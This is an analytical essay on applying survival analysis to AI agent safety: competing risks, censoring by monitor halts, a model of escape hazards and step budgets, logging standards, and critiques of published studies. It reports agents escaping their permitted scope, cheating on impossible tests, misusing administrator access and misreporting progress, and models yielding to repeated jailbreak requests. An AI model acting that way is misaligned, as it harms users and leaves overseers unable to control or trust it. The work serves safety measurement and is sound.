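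*Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends accounting for competing events when they are at least as numerous as the event of interest, or when their share exceeds 10%. The life table meets both conditions, and nearly any log of an agent that usually finishes its work will too.

### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

Analysts usually estimate cumulative incidence with the Aalen-Johansen estimator. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) describes it in two stages for medical data. For agent episodes, the analyst first works out the share still running before each step, counting both unsafe actions and completions as endings. The analyst then multiplies that share by the hazard of an unsafe action at that step and adds the result to a running total.

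| Step | Share still running | Hazard of an unsafe action | Added risk | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2/100 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 90% | 3/90 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 70% | 7/70 | 7% | 12% |

The Kaplan-Meier calculation uses the same hazards but multiplies each by the share of episodes that would still be safe if none could finish. At step 3 that share is 94.7% rather than 70%, so the step adds 9.5 percentage points of risk instead of 7.

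In this table, counting the unsafe episodes also gives 12%, because the analyst observed every episode until it ended or completed step 3. The estimator becomes necessary when some episodes are censored early. Suppose that 10 of the 17 episodes that left after step 2 had finished, but server crashes cut off the other seven. The estimated share still running before step 3 is then 77%, and the cumulative incidence rises to 5% + 77% × 7/70, or 12.7%. The estimator assigns the seven crashed episodes the same 10% risk at step 3 as the 70 that continued, which adds 0.7 expected unsafe episodes to the 12 in the log.

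### Informative censoring

If episodes end early for reasons related to the agent's risk of taking a harmful action, the hazard estimate is biased. Statisticians call this informative censoring. Crashes, for example, bias the estimate unless they are unrelated to that risk.

For a given task, when an outside limit ends the episode must be independent of when the outcome would have been settled. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) states this condition for forecasts of whether an agent will succeed at its task, but it also applies to harm. A budget fixed in advance satisfies the condition, but halting episodes that look bad does not.

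Suppose an operator watches 100 episodes and, at step 20, halts ten that look suspicious. Five of those ten would have turned unsafe by step 50 if they had kept running. Two of the other 90 turn unsafe by then.

| What the analyst does | Risk by step 50 |
|---|---|
| Counts the halts as a competing event | 2% |
| Counts the halts as censoring | 2.2% |
| Lets all 100 episodes run | 7% |

The 2% is correct for this agent with this operator. The 2.2% is meant to estimate the agent's risk without an operator, but it is far below 7% because it rests on the assumption that the ten suspicious episodes were no riskier than the rest. No statistical method can recover the 7% from this log without further assumptions. To measure it, someone would have to let a few suspicious episodes continue, presumably in a sandbox.

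The log should record why a user intervened, because a user who corrects the agent may well be preventing a harmful action, while one who already has enough help probably isn't. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive in 17%, and because they had already received enough help in 7%.

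Crashes need the same scrutiny, because an agent that deletes system files can crash its own sandbox, and dropping crashed episodes would then remove some of the worst ones. *Benchmarks as Software* excludes trials with infrastructure errors, about 27% of the total, from its breakdown of failures, which is sensible if the causes are failed logins and interrupted connections.

Even a fixed budget can bias the hazard estimate if it limits tokens while the analyst counts steps. A struggling agent may write much more at each step and so reach the limit after fewer steps. If struggling episodes are also riskier, the later steps will be missing those riskier episodes.

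### Bouke's competing-hazards model

Bouke's model, published in a single-author preprint dated 1 October 2026, has a separate hazard for each way an episode can end. At any step, the episode can end in completion within the permitted scope, a safe stop, or an escape, which is an action with an actual effect outside that scope. If a monitor can halt the agent, a halt is a fourth ending.

Call the hazards of these endings s (completion), g (safe stop), e (escape) and d (monitor), and their sum h. The cumulative incidence of escape within a budget of K steps is

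F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − h₁) + e₃(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + …

with one term for each step up to K. Each term is the chance that the episode is still running at that step, multiplied by the escape hazard. This is the Aalen-Johansen calculation with known hazards in place of estimated ones. As Bouke says, the formula isn't new, and what the preprint adds is the choice of endings and the treatment of the budget as the agent's exposure to risk.

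If the hazards are constant, the sum simplifies to

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

With an unlimited budget, the risk is simply e/h, the escape hazard's share of the total.

Bouke compares two agents that have no safe stops and no monitor, and that are as likely to escape as to finish at each step. Without a step limit, both would escape in half of their episodes. With a budget of ten steps, the agent with escape and completion hazards of 0.01 each has a 9.1% risk of escape (the preprint prints 0.092), and the agent with hazards of 0.10 each has a 44.6% risk. After ten steps, 82% of the first agent's episodes are still running, compared with 11% of the second's. The ratio of escapes to completions therefore doesn't determine the risk unless the total hazard or the budget is also given.

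The formula can also be turned round to give the largest budget that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance ε:

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If an agent has an escape hazard of 0.01% per step and a completion hazard of 2% per step, the largest budget that keeps the risk of escape within 0.1% per episode is 11 steps. For a tolerance of 0.5%, no limit is needed, because the risk levels off at 0.498%. Treating completion as censoring would put the risk at 4.9% by step 500, about ten times the share of episodes that would actually end in escape.

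This reassurance does not hold if the task is impossible, because the completion hazard is then zero. If the agent never stops and nobody halts it, it will eventually escape. A safe-stop hazard of only 1% per step brings the eventual risk back down to 1%. Bouke concludes that safe stopping deserves as much attention as escapes.

ImpossibleBench, one of the evaluations in the preprint, partly supports this. Its programming tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set, but on 9% when it could flag a task for a person. Bouke warns that we can't tell from these two rates why cheating fell. The agent may have stopped before it would have cheated, or the option to flag tasks may have made it less inclined to cheat.

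Bouke also splits the escape hazard into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope and b is the probability that the attempt takes effect. Training mostly affects a, while permissions and sandboxes mostly affect b. In one experiment Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs but carried it out in only 41%. The two factors don't fully separate the agent from its surroundings, because an agent may behave differently after its first attempt is blocked.

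The budget formula assumes that the hazards stay the same when the budget changes. They may change if the agent knows its budget, since an agent with three steps left could be more likely to take a shortcut than one with 300. The risk estimate would still be valid at the tested budget, but the analyst couldn't use it to predict the risk at another budget.

### Comparing two versions of a model

To check whether safety training has worked, a developer can run the old and new versions of a model on the same tasks with the same budget. Comparing their cumulative incidences of harmful actions shows the training's overall effect. Regression can also adjust for other differences, such as task type or available tools.

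The simplest regression for agent logs is discrete-time logistic regression. The analyst makes a table with one row for every step of every episode, and marks the row 1 if the first unsafe action came at that step and 0 if not. An episode that ran for 30 safe steps before its budget ended contributes 30 zeros and then drops out, so censoring needs no special treatment. The model is

log(hₜ/(1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + βx

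where x is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The αₜ terms let the hazard take any shape over time, and β measures the difference between the versions. Bogdanov and colleagues fitted this kind of model to the marshmallow test, with an αₜ for each step and further terms for the model family and the experimental conditions. When unsafe actions are rare, the analyst has to replace the separate αₜ terms with a smooth curve or a few longer intervals.

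The number e^β is an odds ratio. If β is −0.69, training has halved the odds of an unsafe action at each step. This is nearly the same as halving the hazard when the hazard is small, say from 1% to 0.5%, but not when it is large. In an example in *A DAG-based comparison of interventional effect underestimation*, an odds ratio of one half reduces a hazard of 1/3 to 1/5, whereas halving the hazard would give 1/6.

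Medical researchers more often use the Cox model, which treats time as continuous and estimates the hazard ratio, the new version's hazard divided by the old one's. Each time an episode turns unsafe, the calculation compares it with all the episodes still running at that moment. Suppose 60 episodes of the old version and 40 of the new one were running. If the versions are equally risky, the unsafe episode had a 60% chance of belonging to the old version. If the new version has half the hazard, its 40 episodes count as 20, and the chance was 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. The Cox estimate is the hazard ratio that makes the whole sequence of such events most probable. The method doesn't assume anything about how the hazard changes over time, but, according to *Assessment of proportional hazard assumption in aggregate data*, it does assume that the ratio between the two groups stays constant. When agents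 act in discrete steps, many events happen at exactly the same time, so the logistic version is more convenient.

Both regressions can handle competing events by removing an episode from the calculation once it has finished or stopped. They compare hazards, however, and a lower hazard doesn't guarantee a lower risk per episode. Suppose training halves the escape hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% per step, but also halves the agent's chance of finishing at each step from 5% to 2.5%. The hazard ratio is 0.5, but with a generous budget both versions escape in about 2% of episodes, because the new version's episodes last about twice as long. A developer who reports a hazard ratio for unsafe actions should therefore also report hazard ratios for completions and safe stops, or at least the cumulative incidences.

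### When the curves cross

A single hazard ratio is misleading if the ratio between the two versions' hazards changes during the episode. For example, the old version might misread its instructions in 5% of episodes, do something unsafe at step 1 of those episodes, and otherwise be harmless. The new version might never misread them but have a hazard of 0.2% at every step.

| Steps | Old version: risk | New version: risk | Old version: average safe steps | New version: average safe steps |
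|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 3.9% | 19.05 | 19.62 |
| 100 | 5% | 18.1% | 95.05 | 90.72 |

The survival curves cross at about step 26. The hazard ratio would favour the new version in a 20-step test and the old version in a 100-step test, so neither ratio describes the difference between the versions.

The last two columns hold the restricted mean survival time, which Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose as an alternative to the hazard ratio for clinical trials. It is the average time to the event, counting any time longer than a chosen horizon as equal to the horizon, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to the horizon. In the table, the step with the unsafe action counts towards the average. The measure doesn't depend on a constant hazard ratio, and people can understand it without statistical training. For the marshmallow test, Bogdanov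 and colleagues report an average of 16.5 out of 20 steps before an agent takes the small reward.

The restricted mean still requires a choice of horizon. In the table, the version that is better at 20 steps is worse at 100, which is why Royston and Parmar insist that researchers state the horizon. The restricted mean also gives a late accident less weight than an early one, which is a drawback when measuring harm. An agent that deletes the user's files at step 90 loses 10 of its 100 steps, and one that deletes them at step 5 loses 95, but the user loses the same files. For accidents like that, the cumulative incidence at the budget used in deployment is probably the better comparison.

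The hazard ratio can also drift when neither version changes during the episode. Suppose 10% of tasks are risky and the others carry no risk. On the risky tasks, the old version has a hazard of 2% at every step and the new version 1%, so training has halved the hazard on those tasks. The overall hazard ratio is 0.5 at step 1 but 1.33 by step 100, which makes the new version look more dangerous. The ratio rises because the old version has already taken a harmful action in most of its risky episodes, which no longer count towards its hazard, while more of the new version's risky episodes are still running. Over all 100 steps, the new version's risk is still lower, at 6.3% against 8.7%.

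Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, demonstrate this selection effect with two invented cancer trials. They recommend comparing survival curves, or the difference in survival at a stated time, because both include everyone who started. Other statisticians still defend the hazard ratio as a summary. The case against it seems stronger for agents than for patients, because a developer can usually rerun both versions on the same tasks and so needs a regression model less to make the groups comparable.

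### What published evaluations record

Bouke checked whether the competing-hazards model could be fitted to existing safety evaluations. The search covered January 2025 to 26 September 2026. Evaluations qualified if an agent acts over more than one step and the researchers measure unauthorised actions, shortcuts, stopping, exhausted budgets or persistence. One auditor answered a fixed list of questions about each of the 102 qualifying evaluations, and a script used the answers to determine which hazards could be estimated from the published data. The auditor had read the full primary source for 67 evaluations, part of it or a secondary source for 29, and only the abstract for six.

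| What the evaluation provides | Fully | In part |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe effect or violated specification as an outcome | 87 | – |
| Safe stop as an outcome | 26 | 11 |
| Step-by-step trajectories | 20 | 6 |
| Blocked attempts separate from successful ones | 11 | 12 |
| Exhausted budget separate from failure | 10 | 10 |
| Budget disclosed to the agent | 5 | 2 |

Only 20 of the 102 evaluations recorded both unsafe outcomes and safe stops as outcomes in their own right, so for most of the others nobody can tell how the two compete. For 90 evaluations, the auditor couldn't determine whether the agent knew its budget. The audit counted 79 evaluations as merging an exhausted budget with failure, but some of these just don't mention the distinction, which the audit recorded as a "no". Some of those research teams may have the information in their logs.

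The escape hazard could be estimated for 11 of the 26 evaluations with at least some step-by-step trajectories, in some cases after relabelling the data. The safe-stop hazard could be estimated for three. None of the 26 met every condition of the model. The closest was a study of whether more reasoning effort leads to more unauthorised tool calls. It released 840 trajectories, recorded attempted as well as successful calls, and didn't tell the agent about the limits of 20 and 32 turns, but it had no category for safe stops.

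The exact counts are less certain than the overall finding. A second person answered the same questions for 30 evaluations without seeing the first set of answers, and the two agreed only half the time on what counted as an attempt and on whether the trajectories were public. A third pass rechecked 50 evaluations, including all 26 with trajectories, but the answers for the other 52 come from one person's reading. Bouke calculates that resolving every doubtful answer in one direction would change the 79 to 90, and that no evaluation would meet all the conditions even under the most generous reading. Bouke also acknowledges having designed the questions around the preprint's own model, so an evaluation can fail this audit and still be good for its own purpose.

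### What a log must hold

Bouke's proposed standard is one record per step, and most of it is information that the test software already has. *RestoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair simulations of power grids, already has separate labels for success, an exhausted budget, a timeout, a model failure and a tool failure. In slightly simplified form, the fields are these:

| Field | What the analyst needs it for |
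|---|---|
| Episode, task, model version, and any group of related episodes | Comparing versions, and not treating repeated runs of one task as independent |
| Whether the agent can do the task within its permissions | Separating impossible tasks, where the completion hazard is zero |
| Budget, and whether the agent knows it | Judging whether the results apply to other budgets |
| Step number, in a unit fixed in advance | Counting the episodes at risk at each step |
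| Event at this step: completion, safe stop, blocked attempt, unsafe effect, halt by a monitor, or none | Estimating a hazard for each ending |
| Whether an out-of-scope attempt took effect | Separating the agent's attempts from the environment's protection |
| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software let it | Recognising safe stops that failed |
| Whether a monitor was absent, only watching, or ended the episode | Separating competing events from mere observation |
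| Whether the budget ran out first | Identifying censored episodes |
| Location of the raw trajectory | Checking the labels or redrawing the safety boundary |

The field for attempted stops is useful because an agent can try to stop and fail. In one test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task but couldn't because the command was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. A log that recorded only how episodes ended would have missed these attempts.

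Bouke's list has no field for why a person or a monitor ended the episode. Adding one would help, because the reason largely determines whether the censoring is informative.

Companies may be unwilling to publish whole trajectories, which can contain customers' data. Bouke's fallback is to publish the number of events of each kind at each step. With the number of episodes at the start and the number censored at each step, these counts are enough to compute the Aalen-Johansen estimate. They aren't enough to check the labels, apply a different safety boundary, or account for repeated runs of the same task.

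## What have survival analyses of language models found?

Estimating a hazard curve requires knowing when each event occurred. If the event is a fixed phrase, such as "I eat the marshmallow", software can find the step where it appears. For a harmful action, someone usually has to read the trajectory and decide at which step the behavior became harmful, and two careful readers may choose different steps. The three survival studies in this section measure the time until a premature claim for a reward, a wrong answer and a harmful reply. None of them measures the time until a harmful action taken with a tool, so the shapes of their curves are only indirect evidence about agents that delete files or leak data.

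### Dating the first unsafe action

To test DreamGuard, their filter for agents' actions, Lin and colleagues needed to know when harmful actions occurred in trajectories from four benchmarks. One benchmark, SafetyDrift, already had step-by-step labels, which they checked and kept. For the other three, GPT-5.1 proposed labels, two people reviewed them independently, and the team settled any disagreements.

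The reviewers followed three rules. The action they marked had to lead to a concrete hazard, so a step that merely looked sensitive didn't count. It also had to be the earliest action that crossed the safety boundary on its own, given what the trajectory showed. If the trajectory didn't show clearly where that happened, it kept its unsafe label but was left out of the timing results.

Suppose an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Creating the link is the first unsafe action because only the link exposes confidential data, but the risk had been growing since the agent moved the file.

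The two reviewers chose the same step in 88.1% of cases on the AgentDojo benchmark, 84.9% on Agent Security Bench and 79.6% on ASSE-Security. On all three, they were within one step of each other in about 90% of cases or more. Both were reviewing the same proposed labels, so they may have agreed more often than two people starting from scratch would. A one-step error matters little in a 50-step episode, but it does matter when testing whether the hazard peaks at step 1.

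Leaving out the unclear cases is fine for testing a filter, but it would bias a hazard estimate. If 10 of 100 episodes turn unsafe and the analyst drops three of them because it is unclear when they did, the remaining 97 episodes give a risk of 7.2% instead of 10%. A better option is interval censoring, in which the analyst keeps those episodes and records only that the event happened between, say, steps 12 and 18.

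*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two turns in each of its 1,139 trajectories. The earliest-signal turn is where the first observable warning appears, and the trigger turn is where continuing would lead to irreversible harm. In one example, the signal is the environment's report that files carry a CRITICAL_ASSET tag, and the trigger is the agent's later command to delete them in bulk without confirmation. GPT-4o labelled the trajectories and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them again, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.756 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance). Human checkers agreed with 90.4% of the resulting labels.

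The trigger turn is close to DreamGuard's first unsafe action. The earliest signal is a different event, when danger first becomes visible, and timing it is useful for designing a monitor.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) labels every risky step in trajectories where nobody is attacking the agent. Its 430 risky trajectories contain 978 such steps, an average of 2.3 each, and a survival analysis would use only the first in each trajectory. In one trajectory, a tool fails to look up a hotel's address and the agent makes one up. *HINTBench* labels that claim as a risky step, but it probably wouldn't be the first unsafe action under DreamGuard's rules, because a wrong address causes no concrete hazard until someone acts on it.

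Three people reviewed 1,147 candidate trajectories for HINTBench. All three accepted 685, and Wang and colleagues chose the benchmark's 536 synthetic trajectories from those. Requiring all three to agree makes the labels more reliable, but it is probably easier to tell when the harmful action happens in the remaining trajectories than in those from a real log.

Neither PASTABench nor HINTBench can show when agents tend to turn unsafe, because the designers largely determined the timing. A hazard curve fitted to either set would describe how the trajectories were generated. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the PASTABench trajectories, which had to begin with normal work, continue with a warning and end with a trigger. The simulated agent was instructed to put efficiency before safety. For most of the risky trajectories in HINTBench, a model took a safe trajectory and suggested places to insert one to three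 faults.

HINTBench also tests whether language models can find the risky steps in a trajectory. A prediction counts as correct if it is within three steps of the label, which is generous for trajectories that average 24 steps. The score, F1, combines the share of risky steps found with the share of flagged steps that were correct. Trained people scored 89.6 out of 100, and the best models scored about 60. The models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better. A researcher who used any of the tested models to determine when risky steps occurred would get very noisy times.

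### Where an error enters and where it shows

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It had no authority to change the user directory, so the renaming was its first unsafe action, and it came early in the run. If only the final outcome were recorded, the failure would appear to have happened at the end.

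The paper measures this gap in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, where the event is task failure, not harm. An instance of Claude read each trajectory in full and recorded where the fault originated and where the failure became visible, either as a wrong final output or as the end of the run. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In steps, the median gap was 5.5 and the longest was 126. Many of these runs were short. Of the 88, 59 came from a system whose runs had a median length of nine steps, and 18% of the way through a nine-step run is about the second step.

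In 42% of the 95 runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent with adequate information, and in 26% it was a fabricated fact or result. The gap was long partly because agents rarely corrected themselves. In 68 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error.

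The paper has no figure for how often people would agree with Claude's annotations, but existing human labels allow a partial check. People had already marked the "decisive" mistake in the 88 runs, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the origin at the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin can be reasonable, for instance when a plan already contains the wrong assumption that an agent later acts on. The two steps were at most one apart in 66% of the short runs but only 45% of the long ones, so origins seem harder to date in long runs.

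Crashes can also determine when a failure appears. In 26 of one system's 58 runs in the full corpus, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. An analyst who dated these failures by their symptom would record when the filter shut down the agent.

The 18% figure can't be converted into a hazard either, because all 95 runs failed and the number of runs still free of faults at each point is unknown. A run's length may also depend on the error. The agent in the example waited for 81 turns after its mistake, which made the run longer and so placed the mistake earlier as a percentage of the run.

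### What a wrong date does to a hazard curve

Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance per step of making its first serious error. Once it has made the error, there is a 10% chance at each later step that the error shows. An analyst who dates the event by its symptom gets a hazard that rises:

| Step | Hazard of making the error | Hazard of the error showing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.6% |
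| 50 | 1% | 0.99% |

A Weibull fit to the last column would give a shape k above 1, even though the agent never becomes more error-prone. The analyst would also underestimate the risk within a fixed number of steps. By step 50, 39.5% of episodes contain the error, but it has become visible in only 32.8%, so the analyst would wrongly count 6.7% of episodes as safe.

Dating events too early has the opposite effect, making a constant hazard look high at the start. Suppose the hazard is 1% at every step, but the analyst records each error five steps early, perhaps because the first warning appeared then. Errors from the first six steps would all be recorded at step 1, giving it a hazard of 5.9%, while every later step would stay at 1%. Random dating mistakes of a step or two in either direction mostly smooth the curve, which can hide a real peak that lasts a single step.

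### Holding out for a larger reward

Bogdanov and colleagues avoided the dating problem by choosing an event that software can detect. In their marshmallow test, an agent earns 1 point for taking the small reward and 2 for waiting through all 20 steps. They ran each model under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the age and appetite of the character the agent played, whether the agent could see what other agents had done, and whether it had to question itself before choosing.

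Their discrete-time logistic regression estimates how much each condition changed the odds of claiming at any given step:

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a child | Plays an adult | 8.65 |
| Plays a senior | Plays an adult | 5.60 |
| No age given | Plays an adult | 0.90 |
| Likes marshmallows | Craves them | 0.45 |
| Neutral about marshmallows | Craves them | 0.26 |
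| No appetite mentioned | Craves them | 0.24 |
| Must question itself | May question itself | 1.10 |
| Works alone | Sees what others do | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 8.65 means that if an agent playing an adult has a hazard of 0.5%, one playing a child has a hazard of about 4.2%. Seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference. Requiring an agent to question itself made it slightly more likely to claim, which is weak evidence that extra deliberation doesn't always help.

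In this regression, each condition and each model shifts the whole hazard curve up or down by one amount, so it can't represent differences in shape between models' curves. The Kaplan-Meier curves show that the shapes do differ. Some models had nearly flat hazards, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each had an early peak, and Devstral Small and Llama 3.1 8B each had two peaks.

The paper reports a median time to the event of about 17 steps across all models, but this can't be the median for the agents that claimed. About 82% of episodes ended without a claim, and the restricted mean was 16.5 steps. If the paper counts from step 0 to step 19, the agents that claimed must have waited only about five steps on average.

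The agents' stated reasons changed over the episode. Among claims in steps 0 to 5, 42.6% cited impulse or craving, compared with 16.0% in steps 14 to 19, when cost-benefit arguments and complaints of fatigue were more common. Bogdanov and colleagues don't treat these reasons as causes. They suggest that the models may be reproducing how people talk about self-control, or that agents early in the episode haven't waited long enough to complain about waiting.

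Taking the small reward is a permitted choice that hurts nobody, so the event is very different from a harmful action. The agent gets the same offer at every step, whereas an agent doing office work only occasionally has a chance to do damage. The largest effects came from asking a model to play a child or a senior, so they may mainly show how well it stays in character.

### Giving in to a persistent user

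Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, measured how many turns a chatbot keeps giving a correct answer when the user repeatedly challenges it. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 subjects, and kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. The user then sent up to eight follow-ups that tried to change the answer, for example with misleading claims, emotional appeals, rudeness, or claims that experts or most people disagree. The event is the first answer that departs from the correct one, and a conversation that stays correct for all eight turns is censored. The dataset contains 36,951 turns.

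Li and colleagues conclude that the risk accelerates over the conversation, largely because accelerated failure time models predicted failures better than Cox models did. In an accelerated failure time model, a condition stretches or shrinks the time to the event, so a factor of 0.5 means that conversations fail in half as many turns. The prediction error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, was about 0.18 for these models and 0.34 for the Cox models.

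This comparison doesn't establish that the hazard rises. The baseline hazard in a Cox model can take any shape, including an accelerating one, so acceleration can't explain why the Cox model predicted worse. The error scores also look odd. One of the accelerated failure time models had an error of 0.000 at turn 8, which would mean perfect prediction, yet 52 of the 140 conversations on which Li and colleagues tested a warning system were still correct after eight turns. The calculation could produce a perfect score if it counted such conversations as failures at turn 8, but then any model that predicted failure in every conversation by that turn would score well.

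The 140 test conversations give more direct evidence that the hazard rose. Of these, 88 failed, on average at turn 5.7. A constant hazard of about 12% per turn would produce the same number of failures, but at turn 3.9 on average. The hazard must therefore have been higher in later turns. Pressure may have built up over the conversation, or the more effective challenges may have tended to come later.

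Li and colleagues also measured how abruptly the user changed the subject. They converted each message into a vector that represents its meaning and took 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors of consecutive messages, which is 0 when the two point the same way. Larger jumps were associated with a much higher hazard. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7, and in the accelerated failure time model, the time to failure was about 15% of what it would otherwise be. But the effect of these jumps changed over the conversation, which violates the Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards, so 4.7 is an average of ratios that differ from turn to turn. The length of the user's messages and most of the subject and difficulty categories passed the test for this assumption.

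The paper's most surprising result is that total drift over a conversation appeared to be protective, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest that language models adapt to a gradually changing conversation. They take the agreement between the two kinds of survival model as evidence that the effect isn't a statistical artefact. But the accelerated failure time model uses one summary of drift per conversation. If that summary adds up drift only until the failure, longer conversations will have more of it because they contain more turns. The Cox model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, so its result is better evidence. A protective effect is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that conversations in the top quarter for total drift failed after a median of 4.2 turns, while low-risk ones lasted 7.8 or more.

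The warning system estimates the chance of a failure in the next two turns, given none by turn t, as 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t), where S is the survival function. It raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, and at some point in 19% of the 52 that didn't. For a simpler alarm based only on drift, the rates were 62% and 32%. Li and colleagues ran both on finished conversations, so they couldn't test whether acting on an alarm would have prevented the wrong answer.

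A model that abandons a correct answer under pressure could do harm if, for example, the question were about medication. But the answers in this test had no consequences, and the models took no actions. The test also applied much more persistent pressure than most agents face from their users.

### The same harmful request, ten times

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) uses an event that is closer to harm, a reply that fulfils a harmful request or gives specific steps towards it. Topol sent each of three small models 60 harmful requests covering misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol repeated each request word for word, in a new conversation each time, until the model complied or had failed to do so ten times.

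From the published survival figures, one can work out when the requests succeeded:

| Model | Attempts 1–5 | Attempts 6–10 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 | 5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 1 | 54 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 2 | 56 |

For Phi-3 Mini, the hazard averaged about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts and 3% over the last five. Topol describes the hazards of the other two models as largely constant, but those models had only six and four events, far too few to tell a constant hazard from a falling or rising one. Phi-3 Mini was clearly easier to break than either of the others (p < 0.0001 for each comparison).

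Despite the paper's title, a model's safety can't degrade in this design. The model has no memory of earlier attempts, so a given request has the same chance of success every time. The hazard for Phi-3 Mini could fall only because the requests it was most likely to answer succeeded early and left the sample. The requests did differ a lot. Of the 20 about misinformation, 16 eventually succeeded, compared with only 5 of the 20 about illegal activities.

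Topol's practical suggestions don't follow from the results. One is to reset the context during the attempts when the hazard is high, but the experiment already reset it for every attempt. Another is that Qwen3 is more suitable for long-running applications because its hazard is low and steady, but the experiment included no long conversations, so it doesn't show how Qwen3 would behave in one.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each reply was harmful, and a judge's errors matter more when an experiment repeats the same request. In a separate check on 749 cases, it disagreed with human labels 17.1% of the time and was inconclusive in another 6.4%. If a judge wrongly flagged just 2% of refusals, ten attempts would produce a false success for 18% of the requests. The rate must have been lower for Qwen3's replies, because the judge flagged only four of nearly 600. But each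 false alarm also ends the series of attempts, so the data include an event that didn't happen, recorded at that attempt.

### Do the shapes agree?

| Study | Event | Clock | Hazard | Distance from a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Takes the smaller reward | Decisions, up to 20 | High at first, then low overall; varies by model | Far: a permitted choice |
| Li and colleagues | Abandons a correct answer | Turns with a persistent user, up to 8 | Seems to rise | Fairly far: a wrong answer in a test |
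| Topol | Gives harmful help | Separate attempts, up to 10 | Falls for one model, unclear for two | Closer: harmful text, but no action |

DreamGuard's results give a little information about when unsafe tool use occurs. On SafetyDrift, the filter stepped in before the first unsafe action in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories, by an average of 3.6 steps, so the first unsafe action in those trajectories must have come at about step 5 or later on average. Late events are expected on SafetyDrift because it tests risks that build up gradually. On the other three benchmarks, which mostly involve more immediate hazards such as injected instructions, the average lead was less than one step. When an agent's unsafe action follows an instruction hidden in a document, its timing depends largely on when the agent opens that document.

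Lin and colleagues also mention two methods, SafetyDrift's and ProbGuard, that estimate the probability of a future violation from a hand-made list of safety states. Both are closer in aim to a hazard model for tool use than anything in the table.

An early peak in the hazard is the closest these studies come to a common pattern. It appears for the marshmallow test as a whole and for Phi-3 Mini. It would also fit the finding in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* that more than half of the unsafe episodes it examined became unsafe within two turns, although that analysis had no safe episodes for comparison. The study of persistent users suggests the opposite, but it excluded every conversation in which the first answer was wrong, which is where an early peak would have appeared.

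But the pattern doesn't hold for every model or task. In the marshmallow test, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, while other models had early peaks. In the household simulation described earlier, the hazard of a first mistake didn't fall as the episode went on. The early peaks may also have different causes, because Phi-3 Mini's peak comes entirely from differences between requests.

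The studies may disagree partly because they measure time differently. In the conversations with persistent users, all the earlier pressure is still in the model's context at each new turn, so its situation keeps changing. Topol's repeated requests give the model the same situation each time, and the marshmallow test changes little from one step to the next. It would make sense for the hazard to rise only in the conversations, but the studies also differ in their models, events and lengths, so their results don't establish that this is the reason. An agent at work is probably more like the model in a long conversation, because the results of its earlier actions stay in its context and files.

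## Does the hazard fall during an episode, or do the risky episodes drop out first?

A pooled hazard can fall because each episode becomes safer as it goes on, or only because the riskiest episodes turn unsafe early and the ones that remain are safer. Researchers have argued for more than a year about what METR's data imply for AI agents, although those data record task failures rather than harmful actions.

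### Two groups with constant hazards

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, illustrate the selection effect most simply with a population in which 80% have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the other 20% have a constant hazard of 0.01. Here is the same example for 1,000 agent episodes, with those hazards per step.

| Safe steps so far | High-risk episodes left | Low-risk episodes left | Pooled hazard at the next step |
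|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 170 | 156 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 36 | 121 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 73 | 1.1% |

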